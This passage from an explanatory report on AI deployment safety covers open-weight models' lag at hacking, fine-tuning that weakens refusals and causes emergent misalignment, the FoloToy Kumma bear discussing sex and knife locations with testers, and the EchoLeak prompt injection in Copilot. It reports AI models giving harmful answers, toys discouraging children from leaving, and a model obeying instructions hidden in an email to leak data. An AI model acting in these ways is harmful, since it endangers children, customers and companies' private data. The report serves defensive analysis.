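Somebody then has to act on the flags. If the filter flags 1% of 10,000 daily messages, staff have 100 to review every day, most of them probably innocent. Staff also need the authority to block an account, a way for wrongly blocked customers to complain, and a plan for responding to a credible threat.

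Downloaded models bring some risks of their own. The standard instructions on K3.1 Pro's download page include a setting that lets code supplied with the model run on the user's machine. The shop should have someone review that code, and review it again before installing an update. The model also has its own licence, whose terms may differ from those of other open models. Retraining the model on the shop's own chats may accidentally weaken its safety training, as can fine-tuning a hosted model.

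### What the developer gets in return

The shop's tests stay valid for as long as it keeps the same weights, settings and filters. Changes like Microsoft's to its default filters, or Anthropic's to Fable 5's biology classifier, can suddenly alter a hosted application. On the shop's own machines, only the shop makes such changes. Weaknesses therefore persist too, and a newly published jailbreak keeps working until somebody at the shop deals with it.

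With its own filter, the shop can also read the score behind each block, find the threshold that lets questions about toxic gas through, and see what else that threshold allows. It can also build a filter that reads the model's internal activations, as Anthropic does with its newest classifiers. Customers of a hosted model can't do that without the provider's help. A bank or a hospital might build such a filter, though few pool shops would try.

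Privacy improves because conversations can stay on the developer's own systems. A clinic wouldn't have to check whether a provider's zero data retention policy has exceptions for flagged content. It would still have to protect its own logs, and a small clinic may be worse at that than Microsoft.

A provider also can't cut off the shop's access, the way Anthropic cut off Fable 5's customers after the US government's order in June. A government could still ban businesses from using a model, but it would have to enforce the ban against each user instead of sending a letter to one company.

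### When another company hosts the open model

Many developers who use open models pay a company to run them. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights allowed other organisations to host the model too. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the traffic of one host, Fireworks, at over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

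A host like this has the same control over requests and accounts as any other provider. But other hosts can run the same model, and each decides which safeguards to add. One might screen every request, while another screens none. A buyer therefore can't tell what filters an application has just from knowing that it runs on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Hosts can also run different versions of the model, such as a compressed copy that costs less to serve. Moonshot publishes a tool, Kimi Vendor Verifier, for checking whether other companies run its models accurately, but an accurate copy can still have no filter around it. The shop should ask each host which filters are on by default, what happens when they fail, how long it keeps conversations and whether it announces version changes. The shop should then send each host the same harmful and harmless test questions, because the host's sales staff may give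 out-of-date answers.

By renting, the shop gives up some of the benefits of running the model itself. The host can read the conversations unless the contract and the technical setup prevent it, and it can update or withdraw the model. But if the host withdraws it, the shop can take the same weights to another host, which nobody could do with Fable 5 in June. The instructions and most of the test results should carry over. The old host's filters won't, so a hurried move could leave the assistant less protected even though it behaves the same on an ordinary day.

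### If attackers can download a model anyway

An attacker blocked by Anthropic's classifiers can switch to Kimi or to GLM, the open-weight model family from the Chinese company Z.ai. If the open model is nearly as good, hosted safeguards barely slow attackers while still inconveniencing honest customers. Western intelligence agencies believe that nobody can now confine AI's offensive hacking abilities to well-meaning users. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, agrees and adds that open-weight models have become extremely useful for offensive hacking.

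The strength of this argument depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the day when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on an index of general ability. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 reached 93 days before 3 December. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months on its own index for early 2026.

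Open models are further behind in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, then the best open model, scored 160. GPT-5.4 from March scored 157, GPT-5.5 from April scored 162, and the current leaders scored 171. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a shorter lag in July, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

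| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI (the UK institute), July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |

The lag keeps growing until the next open release, so it overstates how long an attacker had to wait. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, Fable 5.1 had been ahead for 64 days, not 93. GLM-5.3 had already been available for more than a month when Barry measured its lag. Moonshot also deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro at hacking, so its three-month lag in general ability is a poor guide to its lag at hacking.

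An average can also hide a wide gap on the most dangerous tasks. In the government tests, Kimi K3 scored 32% on a set of exploit tasks, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But K3 didn't reach the final stage, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models reached it in 20 on average. NIST, the US standards institute, cautions that K3's overall cyber rating is less certain than the others because it comes from this one benchmark. K3.1 Pro scores much higher than K3 on Moonshot's own test, so the gap in reaching the final stage may already have narrowed.

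The testers also switched off the safeguards around the American closed models, which are on in the public versions. An attacker who can't defeat those safeguards gets the abilities the testers measured only when an open model catches up, so the safeguards delay that attacker by some months. Where a provider's safeguards are weak, as FAR.AI found with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they cause almost no delay, and some attackers needn't wait for an open model.

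Hosted safeguards may affect how quickly open models improve. A US official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weak hacking results fit the accusation. The public Fable 5 hands most hacking requests to a weaker model, so copied answers would contain little of Fable 5's own hacking skill. The accusation remains unproven, but if it is true, redirecting those requests also kept some hacking skill out of an open model.

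A delay helps only if defenders use it. In cybersecurity, they can use the stronger model to find and repair flaws before attackers have one like it, but they have to be quick. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per release. A delay of a few months probably helps less against biological weapons, since developing a vaccine takes longer than patching a browser.

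So far the open models haven't caused the disaster that some people predicted. Lambert (2026) had argued in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 matched the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April, and that little had happened in the month after GLM-5.3's release. After a wave of serious software flaws emerged in October, Lambert largely stood by this but admitted being nervous, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for a period of expensive repairs. A working exploit is also only one step of an attack. In the Firefox case, the attacker still has to get people to visit a prepared website.

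Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Safeguards at a few providers can't keep hacking skills from attackers permanently, but even a short delay is valuable, because several months can matter to a hospital or anyone else with a lot of software to repair.

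### Why the lag doesn't matter to the pool shop

Even if the lag shrank to zero, the shop's assistant would give the same advice about acid and chlorine, because the customer in the garage is not looking for an unfiltered model.

The same is true of a homework application for fourteen-year-olds. A pupil who mentions wanting to hurt themselves won't download 1.4 terabytes of weights because the application declined to discuss methods. A filter that detects the message and shows a helpline number can protect that pupil even if every model is free to download. The argument that people can get the same thing elsewhere applies to determined attackers, but it is much weaker when the person at risk is the user.

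Better open models do affect the shop in one way, because the people trying to break into its website will have them. They can attack the shop whether its assistant runs on Claude or Kimi, or even if it has no assistant. The shop needs to install software updates promptly and tightly limit what any assistant it runs can reach.

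## Fine-tuning through an API, when the customer changes the model

A developer can change some hosted models without holding the weights. In fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples of the answers it wants, and the provider trains a copy of the model on them. The pool shop might send 500 of its staff's best replies so that the assistant picks up their tone. The provider keeps the new weights on its servers, and the shop gets a new model name to use in its requests. The provider's published safety results don't cover this new model.

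### From the training file to live traffic

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* (June 2026) describes four steps: build a set of examples, upload it, start a training job and evaluate the result. An example typically contains the developer's instructions, a user's message and the answer the model should give. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and suggests starting with 50.

Training changes the weights to make the desired answers more likely. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as choosing the change Δθ that minimises

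Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where θ is the original weights, and sᵢ, uᵢ and aᵢ are the instructions, the user's message and the desired answer in example i. The sum depends only on how well the model reproduces the developer's answers. It contains no term for refusing dangerous requests, so unless the examples include refusals, the old ones survive only if training happens to leave them alone.

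A provider can check the examples before training, the finished model before anyone uses it, and the requests and answers once it is in service.

Microsoft screens training examples on Azure. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job (Microsoft, March 2025). Permission to loosen the live filters doesn't necessarily loosen this check. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described an organisation that had this permission, but Azure still rejected its job because it included violent examples, which the organisation needed to train a classifier.

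Screening also misses harmful content. In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran 100 harmful sample answers through OpenAI's Moderation API, which flagged 21. GPT-4, given written instructions, flagged all 100, so much better screening was already possible.

OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, such as hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and names the category. A model that passes has stayed within OpenAI's limits, but it may still refuse less reliably than it did before fine-tuning. OpenAI also tells developers to run their own evaluations. Microsoft, too, tests fine-tuned models for harmful answers before customers can deploy them.

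These tests can give different results for the same data. A developer reported in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that he or she had retrained GPT-4.1 mini with the same settings on examples that had passed earlier, and the new model failed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again, which suggests that the fault was in the test.

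Checks on live traffic depend on the model as well as the provider. Azure lets customers apply its content filters when they deploy a fine-tuned model. OpenAI describes its live classifiers as a feature of GPT-5 and later models (June 2026), but the models it lets customers train on examples belong to the older GPT-4.1 family, so those classifiers may not cover a fine-tuned GPT-4.1.

### Harmless examples that weakened refusals

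Qi and colleagues tested what happens when a customer with no bad intentions fine-tunes a model. They used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used public collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers, and did the same with Llama 2, a small open-weight model.

Before and after training, they sent each model 330 requests that broke OpenAI's or Meta's usage policies, 30 in each of 11 categories. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the rates below are the share of answers that scored 5.

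| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ between collections because each came with its own standard instructions, which the researchers kept the same before and after fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave about 18 fully harmful answers before fine-tuning on Alpaca and about 105 after one pass through the data. Screening for harmful content would not have prevented this, because the researchers chose data meant only to make the model more useful.

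Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training on only helpful answers may push it towards helping with everything. Their experiments don't settle which explanation is right. In tests on Llama 2, larger learning rates (how far each step moves the weights) and smaller batches of examples generally made the damage worse.

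In both models, fine-tuning weakened refusals concerning malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than others. A developer who tested only hate speech refusals after training could therefore conclude that little had changed.

Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped only partly. Mixing 250 into the Alpaca dataset reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000, the rate was 22.1%, still four times what it was before fine-tuning.

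GPT-3.5 Turbo is now very old, and Alpaca and Dolly cover far more subjects than a pool shop's chat logs, so we can't use these rates to predict what would happen to the shop's assistant. But they show that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the customer means no harm and the data is clean. People can also fine-tune a model to remove its refusals on purpose, which Qi and colleagues found easy and cheap in 2023.

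### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also led it to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They used OpenAI's API to train the model on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws, without mentioning them. On eight selected open-ended questions, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

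The researchers trained other copies as controls. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and training on the same insecure code mostly didn't either when the user had asked for it for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats this second control as the one that defines the phenomenon, because the code hardly changes but the implied intent does. An assistant is doing its job when it gives flawed code to a teacher who asked for it, but it harms a customer who doesn't know the code is flawed.

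The model trained on insecure code still refused most direct requests for harmful help. A test like the one Qi and colleagues used, which counts answers to forbidden requests, could therefore have missed much of the problem.

Few businesses would deliberately train an assistant on sabotaged code, but other bad examples can have a similar effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the effect after training on incorrect answers in many fields, and also during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of sample answers. If the pool shop's old chats included a lot of wrong advice about chemicals, training on them might also make the assistant behave badly on unrelated subjects.

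The leading explanation is that models learn many kinds of character from their initial training text, including malicious ones, and that the bad examples strengthen a malicious one. *Persona Features* identified a pattern of internal activity it calls a "toxic persona". The 2026 study of the persona subspace tested the idea by removing a shared persona pattern from the model's internal activity throughout training, which cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the pattern to a model that had not had the bad training raised the rate to as high as 45.4%. These interventions are much better evidence than a correlation because they worked in both directions.

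In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of such patterns and found recurring stories about villains, domination and "harmful agency". Training on those documents didn't reliably cause the effect, but training on artificial questions and answers made from the same content did. Fine-tuning services ask for that same question-and-answer format, so a developer can't assume that material is safe for training just because models have already read similar text on the web.

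Later replications make the effect look less general than the first reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, with cases concentrated among DeepSeek and Qwen models of more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. On closed APIs, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment with almost no loss of task performance.

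*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found that small details of the training data made a large difference. At first, a few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, much as *Persona Features* had reported, but the length of the answers explained most of that recovery. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could again push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. A handful of good examples may therefore not permanently fix a problem that a developer finds.

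The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual misalignment rates shift with the questions, the AI judge and the cut-off for a bad answer, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than misalignment. The paper tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour across eight open-weight models and 13 training sets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. Betley's 20% is therefore best read as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of the risk of fine-tuning in general.

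### What the outside classifiers still catch

A system card reports how often the original model refused, invented facts or obeyed hidden instructions. After fine-tuning, those figures are at best a starting estimate of the new model's behavior. The provider's classifiers, if they cover the fine-tuned model at all, check its answers by the same rules as before.

Filters may have much more to catch after fine-tuning, though. Suppose 1,000 people ask for harmful help and a filter stops 90% of harmful answers. At the rates Qi and colleagues measured with Alpaca, the original model would produce 55 harmful answers, and five or six would reach a user. The fine-tuned model would produce 318, and about 32 would reach a user, nearly six times as many, even though the filter was just as accurate.

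The kind of harm matters more for an ordinary application.

| What the fine-tuned model might do | Would an outside classifier catch it? |
|---|---|
| Write threats, hate speech or encouragement of self-harm | Often, if the classifier covers that category and the text is severe enough |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Often, if the provider's specialised classifiers cover this model |
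| Tell a customer that acid and chlorine mix safely | Probably not, because the answer sounds harmless |
| Promise a refund that the shop doesn't offer | Not without a check against the shop's policy |
| Give an honest user insecure code | Probably not; a code scanner would be more suitable |

Betley's result spans more than one category in this table, because a filter might stop the most violent answers from such a model but would probably let through the insecure code and bad advice in a friendly tone.

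Fine-tuning also affects whether hosting keeps dangerous capabilities out of reach. A policy brief on Qi's work from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI argues that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. That is true of the model's built-in refusals, but the provider can still reject a training file, block the resulting model or close the account. Nobody can do that to someone who has altered downloaded weights.

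### Who still offers it in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026 and shut out inactive ones in July. The remaining customers can't start new training jobs from 6 January 2027 (OpenAI, November 2026). Eight days later, OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions.

| Seller | Models a customer can fine-tune | Checks in its documentation |
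|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and nano, for existing customers (June 2026) | Safety test of the finished model in 13 categories (June 2026) |
| Microsoft Azure | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini, some open-weight models; GPT-5 in private preview (May 2026) | Screening of examples and a safety test of the finished model (March 2025) |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, in preview (June 2026) | Optional quality evaluation (July 2026) |

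The Azure list comes from Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* and may have changed since May. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), Microsoft extended training on those two older models for current customers.

Google offers fine-tuning on newer models, but not on its best one, Gemini 4 Argon. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record the model's release on 13 October, but as of 21 October they did not mention tuning for it. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional evaluation that scores answers on criteria the developer chooses. The sample code measures fluency, which does not show whether an answer is safe.

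In 2024, Amazon offered fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model at the time, through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called Bedrock the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku in June 2026, alongside several of Amazon's own Nova models.

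A developer who wants to fine-tune a hosted model will therefore usually have to start from an older or smaller one. That can be a poor choice, because a stronger model with good instructions might match the shop's tone without any training, and the provider's safety results would still apply to it.

### Testing the model again

If the shop does fine-tune, it should test the original and new models with the same questions. These should include forbidden requests from several categories, because refusals can weaken in some categories but not others. They should also include open-ended questions unrelated to pools, because Betley's model looked normal on many direct requests. The shop should add its own cases on acid and chlorine, refunds, and reviews that contain hidden instructions.

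The shop should test both models with the instructions it will use in service. Microsoft warns that a fine-tuned model may not perform as expected if its instructions differ from those in its training examples, so the shop should test again if it later rewrites them.

OpenAI and Microsoft save a usable copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the training data and keep the last three. The shop can test all three and choose an earlier one if the last one is less safe but no more useful. It can also lower the learning rate where the service allows it, add examples of good refusals, or decide not to fine-tune. Modifying a model can also create legal duties, which is another reason to keep the test results.

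Saved results also matter because the original model may be retired before the fine-tuned one. Microsoft planned to retire the original GPT-4.1 in October 2026 (June 2026), but it puts fine-tuned models on a separate schedule (May 2026). A customer still using its fine-tuned model after the original is gone could compare it only with the answers it had saved from the original.

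## The FoloToy teddy bear, a harmful product built on a hosted model

A developer can build an unsafe product on a hosted model without fine-tuning it. FoloToy, a toymaker based in Singapore, sold a talking teddy bear called Kumma that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that the bear had told the group's researchers where to find knives and discussed sex in detail. OpenAI suspended FoloToy about a day later, and the bear was back on sale before the end of the month.

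### From Peppa Pig to sex in one conversation

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), PIRG's researchers bought four toys and fully tested three, because the fourth couldn't hold an internet connection. They asked each toy about dangerous household objects. They also asked about sex, drugs and violence, early in a conversation and again in sessions lasting from ten minutes to an hour.

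| Toy | Model | Dangerous objects | Sex, drugs and violence in longer sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoloToy's Kumma (no stated age range) | GPT-4o by default | Said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Discussed many sexual subjects explicitly |
| Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket (ages 3 to 12) | Unclear; Curio lists OpenAI and Perplexity among its service providers | Refused most questions, but said where to find plastic bags | Kept to clear limits |
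| Miko 3, a small robot (ages 5 to 10) | Unclear | Refused most questions, but said where to find plastic bags and matches | Forgot the conversation after a few prompts at most |

In short chats, Kumma was fairly careful. It said cocaine was harmful when asked what it was, and suggested a more cheerful subject. When asked about knives, it mentioned a kitchen drawer and a knife block, and advised asking an adult.

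In the long sessions, however, Kumma discussed sexual topics. In one, a researcher talked with the bear about the cartoon Peppa Pig and innocent things to do on a date, then mentioned "kink". Kumma explained the term, listed several sexual practices and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In others, it brought up explicit subjects that the researchers had not mentioned.

OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. One likely reason is that the developer's instructions come first and make up less of what the model reads as the chat grows. A conversation can also change subject gradually, so a filter that checks one exchange at a time may miss the change.

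Murray and colleagues concede that a child probably wouldn't ask these questions in the same way. The toys also answered the same question differently at different times, so the tests can't show how often a child would hear something like this. Still, a child might have started such a conversation by repeating one word from the playground, because the bear mostly escalated on its own.

In the report, the bear gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match while running Mistral Large rather than OpenAI's model, so OpenAI could not have prevented that answer. Owners could select Mistral Large, made by the French company Mistral, on FoloToy's website.

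### Answers that are harmless to an adult

"In a knife block on the counter" is a good answer for a guest who is helping with dinner and asks where the knives are. It contains no violence or threat, so a filter like Azure's would probably rate it as safe. A filter strict enough to block it would also block ordinary questions from adults who use the same model.

True and serious answers can also be unsuitable for young children. Tangermann (2026) reports that in an NBC News test, the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat advertised for children as young as three, described the killings and rapes of the Rohingya in Myanmar and the Soviet massacre of Polish prisoners. A history student might need those facts, so a provider that removed them from its model would make the model worse for schools.

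General filters usually do have a category for sexual content, so OpenAI's Moderation API might have flagged the worst of Kumma's sexual conversations, but only if FoloToy used it. Murray and colleagues could not establish whether OpenAI required toy companies to use its tools, or whether the companies used them. Some of Kumma's answers also read like sensible advice to adults about trust and consent, and a filter might let those through.

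The provider may be unable to tell who is listening. Talking toys generally turn speech into text before a language model answers, so the model may never receive the voice that would reveal the speaker is a child. If a five-year-old and a babysitter both ask where the matches are, the text is the same. FoloToy knew it was selling a teddy bear, and it could have told the model so or added its own filter for answers unsuitable for children.

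### The controls that belonged to the toymaker

Kumma had no setting for the user's age. Parents could type in some information about their child, but the researchers saw no sign that the bear used it. Grok and Miko 3 took the child's age into account in some form, though Miko 3 told a supposed five-year-old that matches might be in a kitchen drawer or near the fireplace. An instruction to talk as if to a small child is therefore a start, but the developer still has to write down what a small child shouldn't hear and check that the toy doesn't say it.

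Limiting the subjects a toy can discuss gives more certainty. Mattel's Hello Barbie, from 2015, chose its replies from thousands of lines that writers had prepared, so it couldn't say anything they hadn't written. Mattel withdrew it after complaints about hacking and privacy. A modern toy could let the model make up stories and riddles, and send everything else to a parent. Miko 3 offered a much weaker limit, letting parents block up to 15 words or phrases. Few parents would think of the right 15, and a model can describe something without using the blocked words.

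A toy can also be too quick to change the subject. If a child says that somebody is hurting them, the toy should not respond by suggesting a game. The developer needs a separate, carefully written response for such cases and some way to alert an adult. None of the three toys automatically alerted parents when a worrying subject came up.

Session limits would have addressed the drift directly. Miko 3 mostly treated each prompt as a new conversation, which made it less engaging but left little room for gradual escalation. None of the toys had a working limit on playing time. Miko's paid subscription included a time limit, but it applied only to the children's section of the phone app, and the robot kept running past the 30-minute limit the researchers set.

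Some toys also discouraged users from ending the conversation. When a researcher said they were leaving, Grok suggested doing "something fun together instead", and Miko 3 sometimes objected or said it would come along. If safeguards weaken as a chat gets longer, a toy that discourages a child from leaving makes its own safeguards less reliable.

A developer who tests only short chats can easily miss the drift. Suppose, hypothetically, that a toy has a 0.1% chance of giving a harmful answer in each of the first ten exchanges and a 2% chance in each exchange after that. A tester who stops after ten exchanges would see at least one harmful answer in about 1% of conversations. Over 100 exchanges, about 84% of conversations would include one. Tests should therefore last as long as a child might play with the toy.

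FoloToy multiplied this work by offering a choice of models. A toymaker that offers five models has to test its toy with each one, and test again whenever a provider replaces one of them. *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* (Pendley, 2026) warns buyers that a bear bought in November may have changed by February.

### Suspended in a day, back within weeks

PIRG released its report on 13 November 2025. According to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025), PIRG announced the next day that OpenAI had suspended the developer for violating its policies. An NPR story published by Michigan Public (2025) on 20 November dates the suspension to "earlier this week", but given PIRG's announcement, it more likely happened on 13 or 14 November. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension.

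FoloToy also stopped selling its AI toys. Landymore reported in *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market After Getting Caught Telling Kids* that it resumed sales after what the company described as a full week of review and testing. Sales probably resumed on Monday 24 November.

Reports differ on what powered the bear after its return. Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 on the menu where owners choose a model, and concluded that the suspension appeared to be over. AFP, citing FoloToy's website, reported that Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Both could be right if Coze supplied the default and GPT-5.1 was an option. The menu doesn't show whether OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access or FoloToy was getting GPT-5.1 through another seller.

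Because the model was hosted, OpenAI could act against FoloToy within about a day, without affecting its other customers. The suspension presumably also reached bears already sold, whereas a recall depends on parents hearing about it and sending the toy back. If FoloToy had been running downloaded weights, OpenAI would have had no account to close. Blocking individual end users would have been pointless, since the children had done nothing wrong.

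But after the suspension, FoloToy only needed to find another model, and its website already offered one from Mistral. A suspended developer can quickly resume business using a model with weaker safeguards, and the provider that suspended it then has no further influence over the product.

*AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (Daily Voice, 2026) reports that PIRG tested Kumma again in 2026, along with six other toys, and found that it cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. The suspension, the bad publicity, FoloToy's review or a better model may have contributed to the improvement. It isn't clear from PIRG's tests which of these mattered, but they show that a company can fix this kind of failure without discontinuing the toy.

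Other companies had not fixed the problem. The GoLabs AI Panda gave researchers a ten-point list of places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, marketed for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row, although Alilo had announced a rigorous review after the first year. Both toys' safeguards became less reliable as conversations went on, much as Kumma's had a year earlier.

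### Whether OpenAI could have noticed first

OpenAI told PIRG in 2025 that it monitored its services for policy violations. But outsiders found the problem by buying a bear and talking to it. OpenAI may have had earlier warnings it didn't make public, but the timing suggests it acted because of the report.

The provider's traffic probably contained the evidence. If FoloToy instructed the model to play a cuddly bear for children, an automated search could have looked for accounts that combined instructions like that with sexual content in the answers. The combination is a much stronger signal than either alone, and the provider wouldn't need to know any user's age. The search would fail if the instructions never mentioned children, or if the provider kept no conversations to search. It would also miss most of the knife answers, which contain little to search for.

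A model provider can have trouble identifying which account a toy uses. When reporters asked OpenAI about Alilo in December 2025, the company was still investigating whether the toy used its API, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. A toymaker may buy access through an intermediary or under an unfamiliar company name. Testers can check how a toy behaves without knowing which account it uses.

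Providers could make this easier by requiring developers of children's products to declare and name them before getting access. The provider could then buy each product and test it. PIRG's four toys cost $494 altogether, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size, and an afternoon with each would have tested the speech recognition and the toy's own filters as well as the model.

### Should the provider be responsible for children?

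R.J. Cross, who co-wrote both PIRG reports, argued in November 2026 that some AI companies declare their chatbots unsuitable for children but let toymakers use the technology and "leave it up to unvetted third parties to make it safe". The AI companies have far more expertise than a small toymaker. They also supply many toymakers at once, so one good safeguard for children could protect users of dozens of products. Alilo's second failure supports Cross's argument, because a year of public criticism had not made the developer fix its product.

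Providers can reply that they see only the text, not the packaging, the age on the label or the child. A model that treated every user as a five-year-old would be useless to nurses and novelists. Some of the harm also comes from outside the model. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as the title of a violent video game and started talking about the game. In the 2026 tests, the Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, took photographs unexpectedly, even in a mode that was supposed to prevent it, and a classifier on a provider's server could not have stopped the camera.

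That is a good reason not to leave everything to the provider, but it is still reasonable to ask the provider to do more. A provider that doesn't know whether an application is for children can require the developer to tell it, then apply stricter filters only to accounts for children's applications.

OpenAI's policy, as the company described it in late 2025, made developers responsible for most of the work of protecting children. They had to "keep minors safe" and avoid exposing them to unsuitable content. For products aimed at children, OpenAI also required parental consent and compliance with children's privacy law where it applied. Yet OpenAI told PIRG that it did not permit anyone under 13 to use any of its models. It is hard to see how a toy for three-year-olds could comply with that rule, whatever its filters, and the conditions for children's products would make little sense if OpenAI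 enforced the rule strictly. A toymaker should get the provider's current position in writing before building anything, since a product that depends on a loosely enforced rule can suddenly lose access to its model.

Some child-safety groups want more than better filters. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies young people and technology, advised in January 2026 against AI toys for children under five and urged "extreme caution" for those aged 6 to 13. California and New York have passed temporary bans on selling some of these toys.

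Retailers have begun to do some of the vetting that Cross wants from AI companies. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reported on 3 December that Amazon had removed toys from eight brands, including Alilo, GoLabs, Curio and Miko, and now requires sellers of AI toys to get approval in advance. Amazon removed Miko toys even though PIRG had noted improvements in the Miko 3, which let parents switch off its chatbot and protested less when researchers ended a conversation. Amazon hasn't explained how it will test the toys. A useful test would include an hour-long conversation with the finished product, and the approval would need to lapse whenever the toymaker changes the model.

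## EchoLeak and the risk from instructions hidden in documents

An AI office assistant can open people's files, which gives outsiders a reason to attack it. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security published details of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. An attacker could email an employee, and Copilot might then disclose the company's private data, even if the employee never opened the message. Security databases list the flaw as CVE-2025-32711.

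### What was at risk and how Microsoft fixed it

Copilot answers a question by searching the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, then passing what it finds to a language model, which at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that if the search turned up the attacker's email, the model read it together with the company's own documents and could follow the instructions in it. The attacker could obtain anything the model had been given, including the earlier conversation and any files Copilot had just fetched.

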